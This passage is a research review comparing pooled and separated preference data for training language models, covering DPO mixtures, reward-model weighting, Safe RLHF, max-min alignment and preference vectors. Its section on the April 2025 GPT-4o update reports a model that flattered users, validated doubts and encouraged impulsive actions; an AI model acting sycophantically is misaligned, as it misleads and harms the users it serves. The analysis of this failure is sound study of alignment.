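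| Preference data | Number of pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, SFT only | 0 | 50.09 | 56.55 |
| TuluDPO | About 270,000 | 53.96 | 59.56 |
| UltraMix, first version | 170,000 | 54.16 | 60.48 |
| With more mathematics and code | 187,000 | 55.36 | 61.62 |
| Final UltraMix | 190,000 | 56.04 | 62.05 |

Final UltraMix also had the best average for each of the six other models tested. Across all eight models, it beat TuluDPO by 1.1 to 2.5 points using 30% fewer pairs. This is good evidence that developers can pool datasets of uneven quality if they filter them first.

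It is weaker evidence that the removed pairs were mistakes. Annotators disagreed about many pairs in the datasets that Zhang and colleagues studied, often over length or format. If a reward model has learned the majority's taste, filtering with it removes minority preferences along with errors, and the remaining data understate how much annotators disagree. Djuhera and colleagues compared their reward model with another and got similar results, but both could favour the same kinds of response. None of the 14 benchmarks measures refusals or safety, so the scores don't show how the filters affected either.

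The reported task shares also don't match the recipe. They imply that the final version has about 11,000 more information-seeking pairs than the version before it, although the team added only 3,000 pairs of any kind. The benchmark scores may still be right, but it is hard to tell which change to the mixture produced the last improvement.

### Olmo 3's preference mixture

Olmo 3 Instruct, the version of Olmo 3 that answers without writing out its reasoning, is a recent example of a model trained on pooled preference data. Its DPO dataset contains 259,922 prompts.

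| Kind of prompt | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chat and precise instructions | 72,465 | 27.9% |
| Code | 41,647 | 16.0% |
| Science | 35,008 | 13.5% |
| Mathematics | 27,089 | 10.4% |
| Safety | 26,671 | 10.3% |
| UltraFeedback and DaringAnteater | 23,181 | 8.9% |
| Older language tasks and tables | 17,338 | 6.7% |
| Conversations with several turns | 10,000 | 3.8% |
| Multilingual | 6,523 | 2.5% |

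Ettinger and colleagues pooled both prompts and methods of making preference pairs. Some pairs contrast a large model's response with a much smaller one's, as in the data for Olmo 3's reasoning models. For others, GPT-4.1 judged responses from several models. The team also adjusted the data to discourage long answers, because methods for making preference data often reward them.

At first, the GPT-judged pairs gave results no better than the old data, and sometimes worse, even though the team had updated an older recipe with a better judge and newer models. They suspected that most of the responses were now so good that the preferred and rejected ones barely differed. So they included some responses from weaker models in each set and always used the worst response as the rejected one. These changes proved critical, so getting the shares right would not have been enough.

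DPO on the final mixture improved many of the 32-billion-parameter model's abilities at once, raising 18 of 20 scores. Its score on MATH rose from 74.4 to 86.6, and its score on AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, rose from 42.2 to 69.7. The other two scores fell. One instruction-following score dropped slightly, from 87.7 to 87.3, and safety dropped from 92.1 to 88.9, even though about 10% of the prompts in the mixture were safety prompts. The 7-billion-parameter model's safety score rose from 89.5 to 89.9.

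### When several models write the responses

Where the responses come from may matter more for safety than for other abilities. In *More is Less*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) took 10,000 prompts from a safety dataset and created preference pairs in several ways. They used the pairs for DPO on six models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, then tested each on 100 harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate for three of the models.

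| How the researchers made the pairs | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B v0.3 | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own best and worst responses | 16% | 3% | 29% |
| Best and worst from six models of similar size | 26% | 17% | 40% |
| Best and worst from eleven models | 30% | 5% | 39% |
| The dataset's original pairs, with human labels | 27% | 25% | 41% |
| GPT-4o's response preferred, the model's own rejected | 56% | 52% | 66% |

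A reward model chose the best and worst responses in the first three rows. Using only the model's own responses gave the lowest attack success rate for all six models. In a parallel experiment with general prompts, the choice of method made little difference to benchmark scores, so a developer who checked only those scores would miss the difference in attack success rate.

Wang and colleagues think that responses from different models are too easy to tell apart. If GPT-4o wrote every preferred response, a model can lower its training loss by learning GPT-4o's style, without learning what makes a response safe. The loss fell almost to zero within a few steps, and a simple classifier could separate the preferred responses from the rejected ones nearly perfectly.

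The Bradley–Terry loss helps explain why this would stop a model from learning more, since pairs that the model already ranks correctly with confidence have little effect on its training. If style alone raises the probability it gives the correct label from 50% to 99%, each pair has only a fiftieth of its original effect, so the model then learns little about harm from those pairs.

The researchers haven't identified which features of style are responsible. In one setting, where the preferred responses were those people had chosen in the original dataset, the attack success rate was 51%. Matching the lengths of the responses brought the rate to 49%, removing formatting differences raised it to 60%, and matching relevance gave 53%. The safest models came from pairs that were neither very easy nor very hard to tell apart. This may be why Ettinger and colleagues needed more contrast in their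 GPT-judged pairs, while the GPT-4o pairs had too much.

The table also combines the effect of mixing authors with the effect of how the preferred response was chosen. In the last row, the researchers always preferred GPT-4o's response without checking that it was safer. The first three rows all use a reward model, so they better isolate the effect of mixing authors, and the differences between them are smaller. With only 100 test requests, gaps of a few points could easily be chance.

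These results count against using existing pairs written by many models for safety training. Reusing such pairs is a common way to pool public data, and UltraFeedback, one of UltraMix's sources, draws its responses from 17 models. The results don't count against pooling prompts or criteria, because a developer can combine prompts from many datasets and have the model being trained write both responses to each one.

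### Learning a weight for each pair

Giving a whole dataset one weight treats its good and bad pairs alike, and filters like UltraMix's depend on someone's definition of quality. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (Driss, Frick and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate weight for every pair, based on how much the pair improves a reward model's performance on a small, trusted target dataset.

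If ℓᵢ is the Bradley–Terry loss on pair i and wᵢ is its weight, the reward model minimises

w₁ℓ₁ + … + wₙℓₙ

The method finds the weights as follows:

1. Set every weight to 1 and train the reward model for part of a run.
2. Measure its loss on the target dataset.
3. Calculate gᵢ, the amount by which the target loss would change if pair i had a slightly higher weight during that part of the run.
4. Replace wᵢ with wᵢ − η × gᵢ, or with zero if the result is negative, where η is the step size. Continue training, and repeat the whole run several times.

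The number gᵢ is a metagradient, a gradient calculated through the training process itself. DoGE, the method for pretraining mixtures, estimates the effect of one training step on a domain. Driss and colleagues usually estimate effects over 5% to 10% of a run, so they can capture those that take longer to appear.

The main training data are 155,577 human preferences from Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. The two target datasets are Expert, which contains Arena preferences on sophisticated, specialised prompts, and STEM, which contains science, mathematics and code pairs from other collections. Part of each target dataset was kept separate for testing.

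With equal weights, a reward model with 0.5 billion parameters had a loss of 0.6631 on the STEM test pairs, close to the 0.693 it would get by giving both labels a 50% chance. Learned weights lowered the loss to 0.5572. This is equivalent to raising the probability of the correct label from 51.5% to 57.3% on every pair, which is a clear improvement, though the predictions are still weak. In a separate comparison, learned weights reached a loss of 0.578, while the best method for selecting a subset of the pairs reached 0.619.

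The weights also helped with unreliable labels. Adding data that Arena had flagged as coming from bots or attackers could make reward models worse, but learned weights restored performance in almost all cases. Another test combined 45,000 human labels with 110,000 from Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model whose choices matched human labels 68% of the time. The combination did worse than the human labels alone when the weights were equal, but better than either source when they were learned.

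Trusted data can be more useful if developers hold some back for learning weights instead of training on all of it. Driss and colleagues divided a fixed number of STEM pairs between the two uses. Keeping 250 for learning weights and training on the rest worked best, and it beat training on all of them at every budget they tried.

Learning the weights takes several training runs, but developers can do it on a small model. Weights from the 0.5-billion-parameter model also improved reward models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. To weight new data without repeating the search, the researchers learned a formula that calculates a pair's weight from its text.

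The drawback is that the mixture becomes harder to inspect. Unlike the nine rows of the Olmo 3 table, 155,577 separate weights are too many for anyone to read and see what they favour.

### Whose preferences the target represents

Driss and colleagues want to rely less on human judgements about which data are good. Their method shifts that judgement to the choice of target dataset, because a learned weight measures only how much a pair helps a model agree with the target's labels.

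Take the earlier example in which 60% of labels favour a brief answer and 40% a thorough one. Suppose 70% of the people who labelled the target prefer thorough answers. If the labels for thoroughness keep a weight of 1, the reward model matches the target when the labels for brevity have a weight w that satisfies

0.6w / (0.6w + 0.4) = 0.3

The solution is w of about 0.29. If 80% of the target's labellers preferred brevity instead, w would be about 2.67, and the same labels would count about nine times as much.

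The method gives less weight to pairs that raise the target loss, whether their labels are wrong or come from people whose preferences the target leaves out. This matters less for the STEM data, where many labels depend on whether an answer is correct, than for tone, humour or contested moral questions, where a target labelled by one group would lead the method to treat other groups' preferences as noise.

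Developers can check for this if they know who labelled the data. They can compare the average weight of each group's pairs and measure the final model's loss for each group. They can also build the target from a representative sample of users, but a single reward model would still have to combine those users' preferences into one score, which causes the Borda count problems. If half the target's labellers preferred brief answers and half preferred thorough ones, the best weights would give both answers the same score, so the reward model would be no use to either group.

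## The case for keeping conflicting preferences apart

When groups disagree, a pooled reward model gives each answer a single score that can't show who disagreed. People who want to keep preferences apart argue that no choice of mixture weights can recover that information, because the weights only determine which group's preferences the score favors.

Advocates of keeping conflicting preferences apart also object to developers settling the conflicts during data preparation. A filter like UltraMix's, or a learned weight for each preference pair, can shrink one group's influence while appearing only to clean up noise. If each group or criterion has its own score, the developer has to combine the scores with an explicit rule. Other people can then see and dispute the rule, and the developer can change it without relabelling the data.

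### An impossibility result

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, turn the first argument into a theorem. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model to earn high scores from a reward model. They assume that annotators fall into a finite number of groups. If group u supplies a share ηᵤ of the labels and prefers one response to another with probability pᵤ, the pooled reward model learns the average

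p = η₁p₁ + η₂p₂ + …

Suppose a minority supplies 20% of the labels and prefers the brief answer 90% of the time, while the majority prefers it 30% of the time. The pooled rate is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%, which is 12 percentage points from the majority's rate and 48 from the minority's.

The theorem uses a number ε for how distinctive a group is. With two groups, ε is the difference between their probabilities, or 0.6 in this example. With more groups, ε is positive only if the group differs more from some other group than all the rest do. The parameters of the pooled reward model then differ from those that would suit the group by at least

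ε(1 − η) / 4D

where D is an upper limit on the size of the text features that the reward model uses. From this, Chakraborty and colleagues derive a minimum for the alignment gap, the satisfaction a group loses when developers train a language model on the pooled score instead of the group's own:

gap ≥ λ × ε(1 − η) / (64 × β² × L × D²)

Here β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model, and λ and L are constants that depend on the features and the training objective. The guaranteed gap is largest for small groups with unusual preferences.

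The proof assumes that preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, that a score is a weighted sum of fixed features, and that data is unlimited. The published outline of the proof bounds the gap by the square of the difference in parameters, which would give ε²(1 − η)², but the theorem as printed has no square. Both versions imply that some gap exists, but the squared version guarantees a much smaller minimum gap when disagreements are mild.

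Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that training several reward models doesn't remove the gap. If two groups want opposite answers to the same prompt, no single language model can be best for both. Developers can give the groups different models, or keep one model and decide how to divide the loss between the groups.

### Raising the worst-off group's satisfaction

Chakraborty and colleagues keep one language model and train it to make the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. They take this rule from egalitarian ideas in social choice theory, the study of how to combine people's preferences. If Fᵤ(π) is the average score that group u's reward model gives to the responses of language model π, they maximise

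min(F₁(π), F₂(π), …) − β × (distance of π from the starting model)

The method works as follows:

1. Assign each annotator to the reward model that best predicts their choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on the labels of its annotators, and repeat both steps until the groups settle.
3. Find the group with the lowest average score for the language model's current responses.
4. Update the language model to raise that group's score, then return to step 3.

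The rule requires a common scale for satisfaction, which preference labels don't provide. In the earlier example, response A brings 60% of people a benefit of 1, and response B brings the other 40% a benefit of 10. If the model gives A with probability q, the first group gets q on average and the second gets 10(1 − q). Without the distance penalty, the lower of these two averages is highest when they are equal, at q = 10/11, so each group gets about 0.91. Always giving B would produce an average benefit of 4 across everyone. If the developer instead rescales each group's benefits to run from 0 to 1, the rule makes the model give each response half the time.

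Bradley–Terry scores also have no fixed zero, so adding 5 to all of one group's scores can change which group counts as worst off. Someone has to decide how to align the groups' scores before using the rule to protect the worst-off group.

In a small experiment with GPT-2 and film reviews, Chakraborty and colleagues drew 80% of the preference data from a group that wanted positive reviews and 20% from a group that wanted short ones. Training on the pooled data produced positive reviews that were too long, while the max-min method produced reviews that were both positive and short. The majority had almost no preference about length, so this shows that pooling can leave a minority's preference unmet even when meeting it would matter little to the majority. The experiment didn't test groups that want opposite things.

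A larger experiment used the 7-billion-parameter model Tulu 2 and three datasets in which GPT-4 simulated annotators from two groups. The table shows the pooled reward model's accuracy on one dataset and how often each trained language model beat the original Tulu 2 by each group's standards, averaged over all three datasets.

| Training method and ratio of the groups | Reward accuracy, larger group | Reward accuracy, smaller group | Win rate, larger group | Win rate, smaller group |
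|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled, 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 55.2% | 52.9% |
| Pooled, 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 56.3% | 48.2% |
| Pooled, 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 55.0% | 48.0% |
| Pooled, 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 55.0% | 45.4% |
| Max-min | – | – | 56.6% | 57.2% |

Even a 2:1 ratio pushed accuracy for the smaller group below chance. However, balancing the pooled data raised that group's win rate from 45.4% to 52.9%, more than half of the way to the max-min result. The researchers describe an even split of annotators for the max-min method, so the 1:1 row is the fairest comparison. In that row, max-min leads by 4.3 points for the second group and 1.4 for the first, but the test used only 50 prompts, so chance could explain much of the lead.

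### Separate scores for helpfulness and safety

Developers can also separate preferences by criterion, which doesn't require identifying groups of people. For *Llama 2* (2023), Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety because it expected a single model to have difficulty with both. Annotators judged the two criteria under different guidelines, and Meta used a rule to combine the two scores when it trained the chat model.

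Using separate reward models didn't remove the need to choose data ratios, because each model still learned from a fixed mixture. After many experiments, the developers trained the helpfulness model on half helpfulness data and half a mix of Meta's safety pairs and public datasets. They trained the safety model on 90% safety data and 10% helpfulness data. The 10% was especially useful for pairs in which both responses were safe, which made up 47% of Meta's safety data.

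On Meta's helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness model agreed with annotators 63.2% of the time and the safety model 56.2%. On the safety pairs, the safety model agreed 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. When annotators considered one response significantly better on safety, agreement rose to 94.3% for the safety model and 89.9% for the helpfulness model. The helpfulness model did well enough on safety to suggest that one model can learn much of both criteria from a mixture. The developers attributed the differences between the models to tension between the two goals, but they didn't include a single model trained for both in these figures, so the results can't show how much separating the models helped.

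### Safety as a constraint

In a weighted sum of helpfulness and safety, enough extra helpfulness can offset any amount of harm. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) instead sets a limit on harm and maximises helpfulness within it.

Their annotators made separate judgements about each pair. They labelled each response as safe or harmful, using 14 categories of harm, then ranked the two responses once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model R on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model C on the harmlessness labels. If w is the more harmful response in a pair and l the less harmful one, the cost model minimises

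−log σ(C(w) − C(l)) − log σ(s_w × C(w)) − log σ(s_l × C(l))

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), and s is +1 for a harmful response and −1 for a safe one. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it, so zero marks the boundary between them. Without that boundary, the developer couldn't set a limit.

The language model then maximises average R subject to

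average C + d ≤ 0

The developer chooses d, and a larger value makes the limit stricter. Training alternates between improving the language model on R − λC and adjusting λ, the weight on harm. λ rises when average C exceeds the limit and falls when the responses are safe enough, so that the model can improve on helpfulness again.

If training reached an optimum, the weight λ would settle at one value, and fixing it at that value from the start could give the same result. The constraint's main benefit is that developers can choose how much harm to accept and let training find the weight. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. The extreme weights sacrificed one criterion for the other, and the moderate ones, 1 and 2, also did worse than Safe RLHF. Safe RLHF may have done better because it adjusted the weight during training, or because the best fixed weight wasn't among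 the seven they tried.

The Safe RLHF paper also compares its method with training on a single combined preference. Annotators gave one overall label to each pair of responses from the first round, and a model trained on these labels with ordinary RLHF became much more helpful, but its harmlessness improved significantly less than with Safe RLHF. Annotators agreed on 61.7% of the overall labels, compared with 69.0% for helpfulness and 66.5% for safety. This supports asking separate questions, since some of the noise in combined labels seems to come from annotators weighing the criteria differently. But Safe RLHF's cost model also used safe-or-harmful labels, which the combined preference data lacked, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of separate scores.

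For Alpaca-7B, an early open model, three rounds of Safe RLHF reduced the share of harmful responses from 53.1% to 2.5%, and people also rated the model as more helpful. Part of this improvement probably came from new data, because researchers searched for prompts that still produced harmful responses and added them after the first round.

The limit applies to the average cost, so it can allow individual responses that are seriously harmful. Nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of 8 average −0.1, which meets a limit of zero. Dai and colleagues started by requiring every response to be safe, but replaced that rule because reinforcement learning couldn't easily guarantee it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds that Safe RLHF doesn't formally guarantee how likely the trained model is to meet even the average limit,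 and proposes a version that does. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) moves the trade-off to when the model writes its answer, leaving its parameters unchanged.

### A mixture of reward models

Helpfulness and safety are criteria that developers chose in advance. MiCRo, the method from Shen and colleagues, looks for different preferences in ordinary labels that don't say which criterion or group they came from. It fits several Bradley–Terry models at once:

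P(A preferred to B) = f₁(x) × σ(r₁(x, A) − r₁(x, B)) + … + f_K(x) × σ(r_K(x, A) − r_K(x, B))

Each rₖ is a separate reward function. A small network, the router, takes the prompt x as input and outputs the weights f₁(x) to f_K(x), which sum to one. The weights can therefore differ between a request for a joke and a request for a proof. The reward functions share one pretrained model, and each adds only a small layer. A penalty keeps the router from relying on a single function.

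The prompt alone may not reveal what a user wants, so Shen and colleagues also train the router on prompts that state a criterion, with 50 labelled examples for each. They update its weights by the rule

new fₖ ∝ old fₖ × exp(−lossₖ/τ)

where τ controls the size of the change. Suppose two reward functions have equal weight and give the user's preferred response chances of 80% and 40%. With τ = 1, their new weights are in the ratio 0.8 : 0.4, or 67% and 33%.

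The table compares MiCRo with a single pooled reward model and with the approach used in MaxMin-RLHF, a mixture whose weights don't depend on the prompt. RPR consists of response pairs labelled by criteria such as scientific rigour and humour, and preference-700K combines many existing datasets.

| Training data | Test data | Pooled reward model | Mixture with fixed weights | MiCRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
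| RPR | RPR | 65.9% | 78.4% | 82.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer2 | 76.3% | 76.0% | 78.3% |
| HelpSteer2 | RPR | 77.5% | 78.4% | 81.3% |
| preference-700K | RPR | 80.0% | 79.0% | 81.1% |

When Shen and colleagues pooled the RPR labels, the single reward model scored 88.1% on humour but 33.3% on scientific rigour, well below chance. MiCRo scored 91.1% and 81.2%, respectively. However, the researchers had removed training pairs on which all criteria agreed, so the data contained more conflict than an ordinary preference dataset.

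The advantage shrank to only 1.1 points with preference-700K. The fixed-weight mixture did worse than pooling in two of the four tests, so separate reward functions helped reliably only when the router could select between them. Even then, some of the gain may come from the router's extra examples of what the user wanted. A fairer baseline would train the pooled model on those examples too.

Choosing the right reward function is also difficult. When Shen and colleagues picked the best one for each RPR criterion by looking at the test results, average accuracy was 92.1%, about 10 points higher than with the router. The reward functions have no names, and one could represent a harmful preference. Shen and colleagues suggest testing each on safety data and switching off any that favour harmful responses, which isn't possible with a single pooled score.

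### A distribution of preference strengths

People who prefer the same response may differ in how strongly they prefer it. Ordinary DPO uses one constant, β, for every pair. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, replace it with a distribution that they learn during training. The loss for a pair is

−log(average over β of σ(β × Δ))

where Δ is how much more the model favours the chosen response over the rejected one, relative to the starting model. Suppose Δ is 1, and β is equally likely to be 0.5 or 3. The predicted chances of choosing the preferred response are 62% and 95%, which average 79%.

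On PRISM, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO beat its SFT version in 51.1% of comparisons. Drawing β from a Gamma distribution raised this to 62.3%. For a 1-billion-parameter model from another family, the increase from 65.0% to 67.9% was not statistically significant. On HH-RLHF, the Gamma distribution lowered the two models' win rates from 69.3% to 58.2% and from 71.6% to 54.9%. A log-normal distribution gave small gains there.

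MixDPO needs no group labels and takes at most about 10% longer than DPO. On PRISM, it also raised the average preference margin across demographic groups, weighting every group equally. But β is always positive, so for any pair the model must predict that everyone leans towards the same response. If 60% of people always choose a brief answer and 40% always choose a thorough one, MixDPO can represent them only as a population with a weak preference for brevity. Because of this limit, which Imai and colleagues acknowledge, their results support modelling uncertainty more than they support keeping opposite preferences apart.

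### Combining preferences after training

Most of these designs fix the balance during training. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, let developers choose it afterwards. They start four DPO runs from the same SFT model θ₀: one for helpfulness, one for harmlessness, and one for the reverse of each, with the chosen and rejected responses swapped. A preference vector is the difference between the parameters of two opposite models:

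v_help = θ_helpful − θ_unhelpful

v_safe = θ_harmless − θ_harmful

The final model is

θ = θ₀ + a × v_help + b × v_safe

Suppose one parameter is 2.0 in the SFT model, 2.3 in the helpful model and 1.8 in the unhelpful one. Its v_help is then 2.3 − 1.8 = 0.5. If its v_safe is −0.3, setting both a and b to 1 gives 2.0 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 2.2, and lowering b to 0.5 gives 2.35. The calculation takes seconds and requires no training. It also avoids the order effects that Bhandari and colleagues saw when they trained on one objective after another.

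Liang and colleagues compared the method with a pooled version of DPO. In the pooled data, the preferred response in each pair was the less harmful one, or the more helpful one if both were safe. They also tested Safe RLHF and Reward Soup, which trains separate models by reinforcement learning and averages their parameters. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Higher scores are better, and the refusal rate is for harmless factual questions.

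| Method | Helpfulness score | Harmlessness score | Refusal rate | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled DPO, safety first | 0.72 | −0.45 | 6.7% | 1 hour |
| Safe RLHF | 1.58 | 5.44 | 21.2% | 19 hours |
| Reward Soup | 1.81 | 5.57 | 18.9% | 31 hours |
| Preference vectors | 2.00 | 3.25 | 10.1% | 4 hours |

Preference vectors beat pooled DPO on both scores, including on two other models. This is the clearest advantage over pooled training in these studies, but the comparison is uneven because the vectors combine four training runs and may push the model further from its starting point. Using only the helpful and harmless models, without subtracting their opposites, lowered the scores to 1.45 and 1.27. Liang and colleagues didn't try the same method with pooled data, subtracting a pooled model trained on reversed labels from the ordinary pooled one and scaling the result.

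Conflicts can also reappear when developers add the vectors together. On a 3-billion-parameter model, adding an honesty vector to the helpfulness and harmlessness vectors produced an honesty score of 0.35. Adding a fourth vector, for psychologically supportive answers, lowered the honesty score to −0.07 and the helpfulness score from 2.27 to 1.01. All four scores were still better than the SFT model's. The researchers set every coefficient to 1 because that worked well in their tests, and they describe the choice of coefficients as an open problem.

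### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Separate signals can produce a bad result when developers combine them poorly. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

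OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that reinforcement learning for ChatGPT combines several reward signals, whose relative weights shape the model's behaviour. An update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone.

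Changing the weight on one preference signal can reverse which answer scores higher, even if the signals themselves stay the same. Suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than an honest one on the main signal and 2 points higher on user ratings. Adding the ratings to the main signal with a weight of 0.4 puts the honest answer ahead by 0.2. Raising that weight to 0.6 puts the flattering answer ahead by 0.2. Both signals may still be useful on most prompts.

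The case shows that a developer can have separate signals and still release a model with the wrong balance between them. It doesn't establish that user ratings caused the change. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published neither the signals' weights nor a test that removed one change at a time. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data, and the company said memory could worsen sycophancy in some cases.

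This case also can't show whether pooling would have done better or worse, because there was no pooled version to compare. A limit on sycophancy, in the style of Safe RLHF, might have prevented the problem, but it would have required a way to measure sycophancy, and OpenAI had no such test in its release process. Its other tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, so the company released it, although some expert testers felt something was slightly wrong.

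The people who rated answers highly may also have been the ones those answers served badly. Dividing users into groups would not reveal this conflict, because it is within each person, between what they like now and what helps them later. Using one personality for everybody was also part of the problem. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI noted that a single default can't suit all of the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

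### Finding the groups and getting enough data

Keeping people's preferences apart requires some way to distinguish them. The max-min method requires a record of which labels came from the same annotator, and the developer must choose the number of groups. It grouped annotators perfectly after four rounds, but GPT-4 had simulated those annotators from two clearly different groups. Real people may agree with one group about length and another about humour. MiCRo can work without annotator identities, but Shen and colleagues note that few public datasets contain the context it needs, and they relied partly on artificial criteria.

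Dividing the data also leaves less for each group. Suppose there are 1,000 labels on a question, 100 of them from a small group in which 60% prefer brevity. An estimate from those 100 labels will typically be off by about 5 percentage points. If 50% of everyone else prefers brevity, the pooled figure is 51%, which is 9 points too low for the small group, so separating the data gives a more accurate estimate. If 58% of everyone else prefers brevity, the pooled estimate will typically be off by only about 2.4 points, including sampling error, so separating the data gives a less accurate one.

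The impossibility theorem assumes unlimited data, which removes the main advantage of pooling. Supporters of pooling can therefore accept the theorem and still pool the data when disagreements are small. Keeping the groups apart leaves less data for each one, but shared models such as MiCRo's reduce this problem because data from all the groups trains the same language representation and only the final layers differ.

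### Choosing one answer

The hardest objection is that a developer who gives everyone the same answer must still decide between conflicting preferences. In Safe RLHF, the developer does this by setting the cost limit, and with preference vectors, by choosing the coefficients. The max-min rule doesn't assign weights to groups, but it gives great influence to whichever group is hardest to satisfy. A small group that wants harmful answers could determine the result unless the developer excludes it, which is another choice about whose preferences count.

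If a developer combines the scores with fixed weights, separate training may end up close to pooling. The developer can still inspect each score and change the weights later, but this doesn't make the resulting answer fairer. Keeping preferences apart helps most when users can receive different answers, for example by asking for brief replies or choosing a level of technical detail. That solution suits questions of taste better than safety, because dangerous instructions can affect people other than the user who wants them.

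### A test of pooling against separation

The published comparisons often give one side more information or training. A better test would use real annotators with known identities, such as the more than 1,500 in PRISM, and collect repeated labels to separate stable disagreement from noise. Researchers would train three kinds of reward model on the same labels with the same compute: a pooled model that reads only the prompt and response, a pooled model that also reads what is known about the user, and separate models for each group. They should also train versions of both pooled models that give each group equal total weight, since balancing the data helped considerably in the max-min experiment.

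A comparison of separate and pooled models should measure accuracy for people who took no part in training, report results separately for pairs on which groups agree and pairs on which they disagree, and vary the number of labels from the smallest group. If a pooled model given user information matched the separate models, the important step would be telling the model who is asking, and there would be little reason to divide the data. If separate models did better on disputed pairs without losing accuracy on the others, the case for keeping preferences apart would be much stronger.

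Researchers would then train language models with each method and have members of every group judge the answers. When everyone receives the same answer, they should compare the methods over a range of weights, because a single setting can make either method look good. If pooled training could reach the same combinations of satisfaction across groups, keeping preferences separate would make the choice among them easier to see and change, but it wouldn't give people better answers.
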